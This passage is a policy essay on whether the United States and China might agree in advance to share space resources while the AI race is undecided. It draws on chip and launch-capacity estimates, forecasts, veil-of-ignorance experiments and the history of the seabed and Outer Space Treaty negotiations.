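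The gap may have narrowed since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks the best downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind leading American models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). But by late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a gap of up to nine months, citing, among other reasons, export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Serious estimates range from roughly four to nine months.

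A month's lead also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without such reasoning improved by 6 points per year. A seven-month lag therefore grew from 3.5 points to about 8. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, seven months would cover almost six years of progress at the old rate.

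Similarly, the head-start formula from earlier shows that the length of a lag can't determine the odds by itself. If two rivals start industries in space seven months apart, the first gets 60% of the available sunlight when industry doubles every year, but 99% when it doubles every month.

### Chips and data centres

China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (*Huawei Horinger*). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. Horinger reached that level two years later, in August 2026.

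The gap between these sites looks likely to widen. Horinger has more than quadrupled since June 2025, but Epoch projects growth to only 141,000 by early 2028, while the world record has been doubling every seven months. If both trends continued, Horinger would fall from 7% of the record to about 2%. It also gets less computing power from its electricity. It uses 170 megawatts, which is 18% of the 946 that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives for Colossus 2.

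Two sites are too few to represent two countries, and China's total computing power is hard to establish from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers.

Chip supply is better evidence of the national gap. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much of it as Huawei. Epoch AI expects that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production rises, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Multiplying the two gaps suggests that Nvidia's output is roughly 200 times Huawei's now and will still be 100 times as large in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations,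 similarly estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

These figures leave out foreign chips, which China can buy or smuggle. CFR calculates that if the United States had allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. American export policy can therefore change the odds faster than Huawei can. The United States could offer chip exports in a negotiation, or restrict them to improve its own chances instead of negotiating.

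### Rockets

The American lead in launch depends heavily on SpaceX, which carries out most of the country's launches, according to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*. *SCRUBBED* (Colvin, Kim and Rao, 2026) reports that demand for American launches to orbit has passed 180 a year. In August 2026, President Trump set a target of more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

In the podcast episode mentioned earlier, Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its giant reusable rocket, is flying (Forethought). This projection depends on Starship flying often and on rivals having nothing comparable by then.

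China has started to catch up. In the summer of 2026 it recovered an orbital-class booster for the first time, from a state-owned Long March 10B on its maiden flight. The private company LandSpace recovered one within weeks, according to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026). SpaceX first did so in 2015, eleven years earlier. That is a long lag by the standards of AI, although later companies at least know that a reusable rocket can be built.

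How much a 99% share of launch capacity would matter depends on how fast industry grows in space. A country that can launch 99 times as much as its rival starts with 99 times as much equipment, a lead of about 6.6 doublings. If equipment in space copies itself every month, the rival could cancel that lead by starting about seven months earlier. If copying takes a year, the rival would need a head start of nearly seven years. Slow growth would therefore favour the country with the most rockets, but the faster the growth, the more it would matter who first has machines that can build copies of themselves, and so who leads in AI and robotics.

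A dominant launcher could also try to keep others out. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might respond by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

SpaceX is unusual in having both rockets and AI data centres. It could combine the two businesses further by putting data centres in orbit, but Parrack thinks this would require Starship to cut launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less (Forethought, *Will we put data centers in space?*). Owning the most chips in one place doesn't mean a company has the best models, however. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, an older data centre that belongs to SpaceX's AI business.

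### How the lead could change hands

Leadership in space has changed hands before, even at the ordinary speed of human engineering. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person in 1961, but the first people on the Moon were American. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* recounts that the United States later relied on Russian rockets to carry its astronauts for nearly a decade, until 2020. SpaceX delivered its first cargo to the International Space Station only in 2012.

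The leader in AI might also lose its advantage when the race moves from software to factories. China is ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, and self-copying industry would need many of them. Parrack and Davidson consider a case where China pulls ahead on Earth during a rapid industrial expansion, and ask whether an American lead in space could make up for it.

How uncertain the lead is depends a lot on when transformative AI arrives. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave November 2030 as their middle estimate for the first general AI system, with a range from 2028 to 2036. Huawei's first chip with a new stacked design, its main hope of matching Nvidia chip for chip, is due in 2030. In an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one commenter gives China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after that year,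 since China might master the most advanced chip-printing technology while the United States runs short of electricity. This is one person's guess, but an early arrival does favour the United States, and a later one leaves the race more open. That is a problem for the timing argument, because the odds are most lopsided if AI arrives early, when there is also the least time to negotiate.

Theft could help a country that is behind, and DW reports that American accusations of it have raised tensions with China. Copying the outputs of a rival's models narrows the gap but doesn't put the copier ahead. A country that stole the best model would catch up at once, but it would still need chips to run it, and China lacks those. War is harder to account for, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and a war there could hurt the leader more than the country behind it.

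### Rough odds between the United States and China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), forecasters gave Alphabet, which owns Google, a 35% chance of building it first, OpenAI 21% and Anthropic 18%. By June 2026, the forecasts were 33% for Alphabet, 26% for Anthropic and 22% for OpenAI, a total of 81% for the three American companies. The remaining 19% covers other American companies as well as everyone in China, so the forecasters gave China at most a 19% chance of being first. However, there were only 78 forecasters, and they have little to lose by being wrong.

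Being first to AGI doesn't guarantee winning in space, so the next table combines two guesses. The columns vary the chance that the United States reaches AGI before China. The rows vary the chance that whichever country is ahead in AI also gains the decisive advantage in space. Each entry is the resulting chance that the United States wins, assuming one of the two countries does.

| Chance that the leader in AI also wins in space | US first to AGI: 80% | US first to AGI: 90% | US first to AGI: 95% |
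|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that a lead in AI would give either country the same chance of winning in space. The American lead in rockets is a reason to raise the figures slightly. The 74% entry in the second row assumes that the United States has a 20% chance of winning in space if China gets to AGI first. Raising that chance to 50% increases the total only to 77%, because China probably won't get to AGI first.

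A 75% to 90% chance that the United States will lead seems reasonable. This estimate is a guess based on other guesses, and someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 should probably estimate a higher chance.

With logarithmic utility, the prospects for a deal in this range are good. The surplus is about 9,000 of the 10,000 units if the United States has a 75% chance of winning the race, and about 6,000 if it has a 90% chance. If the two powers split the surplus equally, the United States gets 55% of all resources in the first case and 70% in the second. Even with a 90% chance of winning, it would rather accept an even split of all resources than race.

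With square-root utility, the surplus is only about 3,700 units if the United States has a 75% chance of winning, and 1,800 if it has a 90% chance. Dividing that surplus equally gives the United States a share of all the resources almost exactly equal to its chance of winning. It would reject an even split of the resources at any odds in this range, and costly safeguards could rule out any deal at 90%.

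The objection that the winner is already obvious therefore doesn't rule out every deal, at least between governments that dislike risk, but it is a good argument against equal shares. An American government would have to be very risk-averse to give China half, and a Chinese government that expects half may be asking for more than the evidence supports.

### Doubts that a treaty would not remove

Defenders of the timing argument can point to other real uncertainties, but most of these support the argument less than they seem to. The American government doesn't know whether it or a company will control the most powerful AI, the party in office doesn't know whether it will still be governing, and people might lose control of AI altogether.

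A governing party might have an 80% chance of seeing its country win and a 50% chance of still being in office when that happens. If it regards a victory under its domestic opponents as no better than defeat, the risk of losing office halves its expected utility from racing. The same risk also halves its expected utility from signing a treaty, because the opponents might end up controlling the country's share. The risk therefore doesn't change which option is better for the party. To insure itself, the party would need a deal that also protected whoever lost at home, for example by guaranteeing part of the proceeds to every citizen.

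The same goes for a government that fears its own companies. The private sector's share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a government-led project will build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such an AI is built in the United States by 2035. Their average was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The experts' estimate was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%, and a three-hour workshop hardly changed anyone's view.

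A company that builds such a system would still be subject to American law, and governments can tax, buy or seize companies. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 6% chance that an AI company will be a military power five years after AGI (will_aldred 2024, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*). Still, a government that takes this risk seriously has a reason to want rules on space resources that bind companies, because a treaty that only divides the sunlight between states would not protect it from a company that became a military power.

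Losing control of AI is different, because a deal might make it less likely. If the danger were the same with or without a deal, it would cancel out like the election. But suppose racing carries a 20% risk of losing control, a deal cuts the risk to 10%, and losing control is as bad as losing the race. With logarithmic utility, a power with a 99% chance of beating its rival would then accept as few as about 3,300 of the 10,000 units. Without the shared danger, it would insist on at least 9,120.

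A shared danger can therefore give the two powers a stronger reason to agree than uncertainty about who will win, and that reason remains even when the winner is obvious. But this is separate from the veil-of-ignorance argument, because the powers could agree to slow down without dividing space resources. Sharing those resources would, however, remove much of the reason to race.

### Leading companies

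Among companies, the order changes often. On 31 March 2025 Google DeepMind took the top place on Epoch's index from OpenAI, which took it back 16 days later with its o3 model. Google, SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic (with Amazon), Microsoft, and Meta have each had the largest AI data centre at some point since August 2024. Metaculus forecasters raised Anthropic's chance of building the first AGI by eight percentage points in less than a year, and they gave no company more than about a one-in-three chance.

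Uncertainty about which company will lead strongly favors a deal if companies are risk-averse. With logarithmic utility, a company with a 33% chance of winning 10,000 units would trade it for a guaranteed 21. But companies may have close to linear utility, in which case a deal would create almost no surplus for them to divide. Companies may therefore face the most uncertainty and care least about insuring against it.

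SpaceX may also be less uncertain than the others. If control of space depends more on rockets than on having the best model, its position is far stronger than any company's in AI.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American firms with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. This makes China's overall position less dependent on any one company. But an agreement among companies would need many more Chinese signatures than American ones, and could still miss the firm that ends up leading.

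### Countries that cannot lead

Most countries have practically no chance of leading in space, and they know it. The Belfer Center describes how even Europe, which has its own space agency and rocket industry, had to buy flights from SpaceX when delays to Ariane 6 left it without a launcher. In 2025 India became the fourth country to dock spacecraft in orbit, which is impressive but still far from being able to dominate the solar system.

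Countries that can't win want sharing with or without a veil, like the certain latecomer in the earlier example, but the leaders gain no insurance by including them. When the United States promises China a share, it gets a claim on China's winnings in return, but a country that can't win would have no winnings to share.

Other countries don't know whether the United States or China will win, and some have prepared for either outcome. Thailand and Senegal have joined both the Artemis Accords and China's lunar station project, and the European Space Agency works with both powers. Joining both sides has few drawbacks for now, but neither framework guarantees its members a share of the proceeds.

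A few countries have something else to trade. Taiwan makes the advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and South Korea makes much of the memory that Huawei is short of. Their cooperation is valuable to both powers today, but it would lose most of its value once AI-run factories could make the same things elsewhere. An early deal on space resources is better for these countries too, because they will have less to bargain with later, whether or not anyone knows by then who will win.

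## Do the negotiators feel the uncertainty?

A government with a 25% chance of losing the race will still turn down a deal that would protect it if it lost, if its officials think the prize is imaginary, feel sure of winning it, or consider it too distant to matter. Any of these attitudes can prevent a deal, no matter how uncertain the race really is. But officials who consider the prize too distant to matter could also make a deal easier, since people readily give up things they don't value.

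### Doubts that there is a prize

In a March 2025 Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse call it remarkable how few key decision-makers have recognized the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They argue that if each advance in AI is modest, no single one will persuade officials that something serious is happening.

At least one senior official has since come across the idea. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), US Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. But he may not believe it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, gives only a 5% to 20% chance to anything like its own plan, mentioned earlier, for the United States and China to slow AI down together. A deal about sunlight requires more of officials,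 who would have to believe in a vast industry in space as well as in very powerful AI.

In the two-power model, a deal is worthless only to a government that is almost certain the race will never happen. Suppose a government puts the chance of a race at only 1%, and that without one each power keeps its present 10 units. With logarithmic utility and even odds in the race, an equal split would still be worth nearly 4% of whatever the government ended up with. That is a larger share than most countries spend on their armed forces. A government that isn't even discussing the subject must therefore put the chance far below 1%, expect any deal to fail, or, as seems most likely, never have thought about the odds.

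Officials who had consulted forecasters would probably have concluded that they had plenty of time. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

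Forecasts for the end of 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath and an actual result of 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

These results are good evidence that AI may arrive sooner than officials expect, but weak evidence about whether factories in space will follow. They also come from tests that few politicians watch. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. A finance minister who relied on the usual statistics would have seen little reason for alarm.

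### How much confidence a deal can survive

Mutual optimism is the state in which rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. The model in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* leaves it out by assuming that both powers agree on the odds. Without that assumption, let p be A's estimate of its own chance and q be B's estimate of its own. A's certainty equivalent is then 10^(4p) and B's is 10^(4q), so a fixed division can suit both only if

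10^(4p) + 10^(4q) ≤ 10,000

If the two powers are equally confident, each must be willing to accept an even split, so the earlier limit of about 92% applies to both. They could therefore still agree when their estimates added up to almost 185%.

The two sides don't have to be equally confident. The last two columns of the next table use the range suggested earlier for the actual American odds, and show how confident China could be while some fixed division still suited both. The loser keeps 1 unit unless the row gives another figure.

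| Assumption | Limit for each side if both are equally confident | China's limit if the US puts its own chance at 75% | China's limit if the US puts its own chance at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 92% | 99% | 94% |
| Logarithmic utility, loser keeps 1,000 and winner gets 9,000 | 73% | 71% | 46% |
| Square-root utility | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Linear utility | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Under Moorhouse's own assumptions, mutual optimism is hardly a problem, because only near-certainty on both sides would rule out a deal. It is a serious problem under the other assumptions. American officials might think they have a 90% chance of winning while Chinese officials think the odds are even. In that case, no fixed division will suit both if utility is square-root, or if the loser keeps a tenth of everything. With linear utility, any mutual optimism prevents agreement.

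Even when a deal is possible, optimism makes the terms harder to settle. Suppose each side expects an equal split of the surplus but calculates it using its own estimate of the odds. With logarithmic utility, an American government that puts its chance at 90% would expect 70% of the total, while a Chinese government that thinks the odds are even would expect half. Together they would demand 120% of the total.

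Rivals have often been this confident. In 1914 the German and French armies both opened the war with offensives meant to win it quickly, and both failed. In AI, each government knows about its own secret projects but has to guess at its rival's. Talking may not correct the guesses. Fearon pointed out in his 1995 article on the causes of war that a government that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so its rival has a reason not to believe it. Public measurements of models, chips and data centres are harder to dismiss, and they make a Chinese estimate above 90% seem far-fetched, though 50% isn't far-fetched for a government that expects robots and factories to decide the race.

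Powers that are too confident of winning to accept a fixed division could agree on one that depends on the result. Suppose each thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, and they agree that the winner will take 95% of everything and the loser 5%. With logarithmic utility, each values this agreement as much as about 8,200 guaranteed units, compared with 6,310 for an unrestricted race. Each gives up a twentieth of what it would get by winning, and gets 500 times as much if it loses. But both powers would still be almost as eager to win as before, and the deal would still have to be enforced against the winner.

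Mutual optimism also weakens the case for hurrying. Moorhouse's proof that news reduces the expected surplus holds only if both powers share the same beliefs. If each thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, no fixed division is acceptable to both today. If a year of test results then convinces both that A's chance is 80%, the surplus is 8,409 units. Overconfident rivals may therefore do best to sign after they have learned enough to become less confident, but before they know who will win.

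### What people choose behind a veil

Officials might be able to correct for their own confidence by imagining that they don't know which country they represent. In their RAND commentary, Ligor and Matthews doubt that people can do this, but experiments suggest that ordinary people can, at least for a few minutes.

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) asked participants what they would want someone to decide if they didn't know which of the people affected they would be. The participants then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma, and made more utilitarian choices (those that do the most good overall) than people who had not done the exercise. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a question about self-driving cars and a decision about which of two charities would receive a real donation.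 Huang and colleagues found that simply taking other people's perspectives did not explain the effect.

In these dilemmas, most participants had little at stake themselves. A later study comes closer to a negotiation. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people whether hospitals short of ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants normally opposed this, but supported it after imagining that they didn't know whether they were young or old. Their first study had 414 participants, and they repeated it with 1,276.

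In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) included people who really didn't know their position in a group, instead of asking them to imagine not knowing it. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies built around a tree-harvesting game. Each participant joined a group of four, in which some positions had many more trees than others, and chose a rule for an AI assistant, which would either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible. Some participants chose before learning their position and others afterwards.

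In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, ignorance multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6 and 2.2. A multiplier of 2.6 would turn a 50% chance into 72%. Two smaller studies also found an effect, and in one the participants knew the other players were bots. The fifth, with 235 participants, found no significant effect. Its participants saw only charts of who would get what, with the rules labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of described. That is a little worrying for a treaty about percentages, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

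Participants then received a new position at random and said which rule they would choose for another round. For some, the rule they had chosen earlier would now cost them money. In the first of the two large studies, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept the rule that helped the worst-off, compared with 30% of those who had known it. A sharing treaty needs the winner to keep to the agreed rule in the same way. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping the rule.

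The study offers less support for the idea that ignorance works by making people want insurance. Among participants who chose in ignorance in the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices, while mentions of fairness explained 51%. The comparison overstates the role of fairness, because people explained their choices afterwards, and anyone who had helped the worst-off would naturally call that fair. The largest harvesting bonus was only £1.50, and hardly anyone is risk-averse about so little. The experiment therefore can't show how people would behave if they might lose nearly everything.

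The study also offered only two rules. Weidinger and colleagues report that in earlier laboratory studies by Frohlich and colleagues, people behind a veil favoured a mixed rule that guaranteed everyone a minimum and gave some weight to maximising the total. In the two-power model, if each power is equally likely to win, guaranteeing the loser 1,000 units from the winner's share would raise the value of the race to each power from 100 units to 3,000.

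Reflection can make people less selfish without bringing them closer to agreement. UniDistance's page *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment by the economist Michael Kurschilgen in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. They behaved less selfishly afterwards, but their judgements of fairness moved further apart. Something similar could happen between governments. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so equal shares per person would give it roughly 80% of what the two divide, while equal shares per country would give it half.

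There is good reason to doubt that any of this would carry over to officials. The participants answered for themselves, in private, with little or nothing to lose. Weidinger and colleagues promised participants that nobody else in their group would find out who had made the choice. A negotiator answers to a government that knows which country it is, and whose opponents will call any concession a betrayal. The participants also didn't have to reach agreement with a rival who might be cheating. Huang and colleagues recommend the exercise to decision-makers who want to be more impartial, but a negotiator's job is to favor their own country. The experiments are better evidence that members of the public might support fair terms after thinking about the question than that diplomats would propose them.

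### Gains too distant to matter

Governments may also accept that the prize is real and uncertain but care little about it because it is far off. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit counts for 61% of its value if it arrives in ten years, 23% in 30 years and less than 1% in a century. Ministers who expect to leave office within a few years may discount it more steeply.

Moorhouse, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of space governance in 2022, sees this as an opportunity. Any particular nation is less likely to survive to a given date than humanity as a whole, so it should discount the distant future more heavily. A state with a 0.5% chance each year of collapsing or being absorbed by another has a 61% chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. Moorhouse suggests that states may therefore put self-interest aside on questions that matter only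 in the very long run, and vote for what is best for other nations to show that they are cooperative. Moorhouse concedes that it isn't obvious that states do this in practice, and that such agreements may not last long enough to matter.

Indifference is in some ways the opposite of the veil-of-ignorance argument, in which a government wants insurance because it cares a great deal about space resources and doesn't know whether it will win them. An indifferent government could sign even if it were certain of winning, because the resources seem worthless today. The difference matters for timing. If governments sign because they are indifferent, agreement will get harder as soon as they take space seriously, even if nobody yet knows who will lead.

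A state that signed out of indifference might later want to reopen the deal, but it could also come to value the agreement as insurance against losing the AI race. If the terms are fairly even, and governments come to believe the stakes are high while the race is still open, each will have a reason to keep the agreement. If the leader is already obvious by then, only the states behind it will have that reason.

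How much indifference can help depends on the resource. An intelligence explosion could make the Sun's energy valuable within decades, so a government that believed in one would already care about sunlight. It could still be indifferent to most other galaxies, which probes would take billions of years to reach. Governments may therefore give up claims on galaxies fairly readily, but they will probably concede sunlight readily only as long as they don't expect transformative AI soon.

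### Whether belief comes in time

The timing argument works only if governments believe the race is real before they know who will win it. But the same events could settle both questions. An AI system that did a laboratory's research without human help would convince many doubters and also show which country was ahead.

The next table shows how the two changes have opposite effects. Each entry is the largest proportion of its final holdings, whatever their size, that the leader would give up to get a deal. The calculation assumes that utility is logarithmic, the surplus is split equally, and each power keeps its present 10 units if the race never happens.

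| Leader's estimate of the chance that the race will happen | Leader has a 75% chance of winning it | Leader has a 90% chance | Leader has a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 16% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 57% | 25% | 2% |
| 90% | 78% | 40% | 4% |

If belief rises to 50% while the leader's chance of winning is still 75%, a deal becomes extremely attractive. If that chance reaches 99% while officials still doubt that there is a race, the leader would give up practically nothing. Once those officials did believe in the race, a deal would be worth only about 4% to them, and disputes over terms or fears of cheating could easily outweigh that. In this case, officials would never have both believed in the race and been unsure enough of its outcome to reach an agreement.

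Todd's comparison is discouraging on this point, since even people who study AI for a living were slow to see how fast it was moving. The speed of an intelligence explosion also matters. Officials might have time to catch up with events before one country was clearly ahead if it took several years, but probably not if it took a few months.

### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

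MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, suggests a way to get negotiators to believe in an intelligence explosion in time to negotiate. Experts would define in advance a threshold that marks its start. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had crossed that threshold. The United States would commit beforehand to respond by pausing frontier AI development for a month and holding a convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on a long list of subjects, including solar power and other resources in space.

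The threshold is meant to fall in the period when governments believe there is a race but nobody has won it. It should come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion is near, and for AI to help them think it through. It should also come early enough that no country is far more powerful than the rest, so that threats to steal AI models, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons still matter. One possible trigger, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested in 2025, is the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

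A public threshold would help with the boiling-frog problem by turning a gradual change into an event that politicians, journalists and voters could respond to. It would do less to keep the winner unknown. MacAskill thinks the United States can safely pause for a month because its lead will probably be longer than that. But if industry in space doubles every month, a seven-month lead is enough to take 99% of the available sunlight. So a country that could safely pause for a month might already expect to win nearly everything. Checking that rivals had paused could also reveal how far behind they were, which would reduce mutual optimism but also the ignorance the deal depends on.

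MacAskill considers the objection that a front-runner has no reason to stop. One answer is that a pause would lower the risk of theft, disrupted supplies or a pre-emptive attack. Another is that political leaders may fear an intelligence explosion because it could threaten their position at home. These are sensible reasons to negotiate, but neither depends on the front-runner being unsure it will win. The convention could therefore still produce a deal if the winner were obvious, though probably one on the front-runner's terms. MacAskill expects the United States to be in charge in any case, and compares the arrangement to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter was largely written by Americans.

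A month is also very little time to divide the solar system. MacAskill allows for an extension and thinks the plan suits an explosion that builds up over months or a few years, not one that is over in days or weeks. Even then, governments would need to do most of the work beforehand.

MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative to the convention is to agree on substantive rules as soon as possible. If governments waited, officials would understand the situation better and more of them would take it seriously. But governments could combine the two approaches by negotiating shares now and using the convention to confirm them and agree on enforcement. Similarly, new countries often draft most of their constitution well before the constitutional convention meets. Some governments might offer generous terms in these early talks because they doubt that AI will ever cross the threshold.

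## How states have bargained over resources nobody could yet reach

If not knowing their future position makes states willing to share, then states in past negotiations should have accepted sharing while the winners were unknown, and their demands should not have depended on how well they expected to do. Negotiations over the deep seabed, the Moon and satellite orbits all began before most of the countries involved could reach these places.

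States in such talks are often unsure how much a resource is worth or when anyone will reach it. But the timing argument relies on a different uncertainty, about which state will get the resource. A state that knows it is ahead gains no insurance from a sharing rule, even if nobody knows how much the resource is worth.

### The Outer Space Treaty

In their RAND commentary, Ligor and Matthews present the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a successful example of making rules behind a veil of ignorance. Diplomats banned nuclear weapons from orbit and colonial claims on other worlds before they knew how countries would use space. Ligor and Matthews argue that national interests would have biased the drafters if companies could already mine the Moon in 1966.

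National interests were visible anyway. According to Freeman's *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space*, the United States and the Soviet Union, which dominated space during the Cold War, cared most about freedom to reach and use it, while many other countries stressed the treaty's promise that space was "the province of all mankind". Soviet views had also shifted with Soviet capabilities. The Soviet Union at first treated space as an extension of national airspace, but accepted free passage in the years after Sputnik had flown over other countries.

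The two superpowers, though, did not know which of them would land people on the Moon first when they signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. Both had landed only probes there. The treaty's ban on territorial claims protected each of them if the other arrived first. The United States won the race and kept to the ban. In 1969 Congress passed a law declaring that the American flag on the Moon was a symbol of national pride and not a claim to territory. The timing argument depends on this pattern, in which rivals agree on a rule before a race and the winner obeys it afterwards.

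But the United States gave up very little by obeying the treaty. Lunar territory had no commercial value in 1969, and the treaty left Americans free to land anywhere and bring back what they liked. A territorial claim would also have invited the Soviet Union to claim whatever it reached next. The treaty prevented ownership of the Moon but didn't divide anything among states. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, notes that legal scholars generally don't read it as obliging spacefaring states to transfer wealth or technology to others. The United States did share a little, probably without feeling any legal duty to do so. In 1973 President Nixon ordered fragments of Moon rock sent to 135 foreign heads of state, according to Ari.

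The years after the treaty are a bigger problem for Ligor and Matthews's argument. They themselves wrote in 2022 that states had agreed on no new binding and widely supported rules for space since 1976. Throughout that time, nobody knew who would be first to profit from mining the Moon or an asteroid. If this kind of ignorance were enough to produce agreement, states should have agreed on such rules during those 46 years.

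### The deep seabed

The deep seabed is a fuller test because states did agree on how to share its proceeds. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly about the metal-rich nodules that cover parts of the ocean floor. Nobody was mining them yet, but Pardo estimated that an international agency in charge of the seabed could be earning about $6 billion a year by 1975.

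In May 1970 Nixon proposed that countries give up their claims to seabed resources in water deeper than 200 metres and treat those resources as the common heritage of mankind. A draft treaty in August would have let coastal states administer the area nearest to them and keep between a third and a half of the fees. The rest would have gone to international purposes, especially aid to poorer countries. In December the UN General Assembly endorsed the common heritage principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

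When the United States offered to share the revenue, it already had good reason to expect that its companies would be among the winners, so this is a weaker example than it looks of a leading power agreeing to share before anyone knew who would win. It made the offer largely for military reasons. The US Navy depended on free passage, and American officials feared that coastal states would gradually turn rights over the seabed into control of the water above it. Giving up a share of mining revenue was a reasonable concession to prevent that.

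When full negotiations began in 1973, countries' demands closely followed their expected gains. Those with mining companies wanted an international authority that would do little more than issue licences. Developing countries, whose companies couldn't mine at such depths, wanted an international company, the Enterprise, to do the mining. Countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zambia and Zaire, wanted limits on seabed production. Coastal states secured exclusive rights to resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, which included most of the accessible fish and offshore oil, so the resources left to share were mostly ones that countries couldn't yet reach.

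The resulting treaty, the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, still contains substantial sharing rules. A company that wants to mine must propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority then reserves one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries. This is the cake-cutting method described earlier, with the Authority as the outsider that guarantees the choice. Because the company can't choose which part it keeps, it has a reason to divide the area fairly even though it knows who it is.

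The convention also has a sharing rule with fixed percentages. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. It owes 1% of the value of that production in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt. Geography made it fairly clear which countries had shelves this wide. They accepted the payments because the convention also recognised their rights to the shelf, which were worth much more to them.

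By 1982, seabed mining looked closer. An international consortium had lifted hundreds of tonnes of nodules from the Pacific in 1978, and in 1980 the United States had passed a law to license its own companies until a treaty took effect. In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the convention, four voted against it, including the United States, and 17 abstained. President Reagan announced in July that he would not sign it. His objections included compulsory transfers of private technology, limits on production, too little American influence over the Authority's decisions, and later amendments that could bind the United States without its consent.

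The leader's offer to share in 1970 and refusal in 1982 fit the timing argument well, since a lifted veil would explain the refusal. But either of two other changes in those 12 years would also explain it. Reagan's government was much more hostile to international regulation than Nixon's, and the convention required much more than Nixon had offered.

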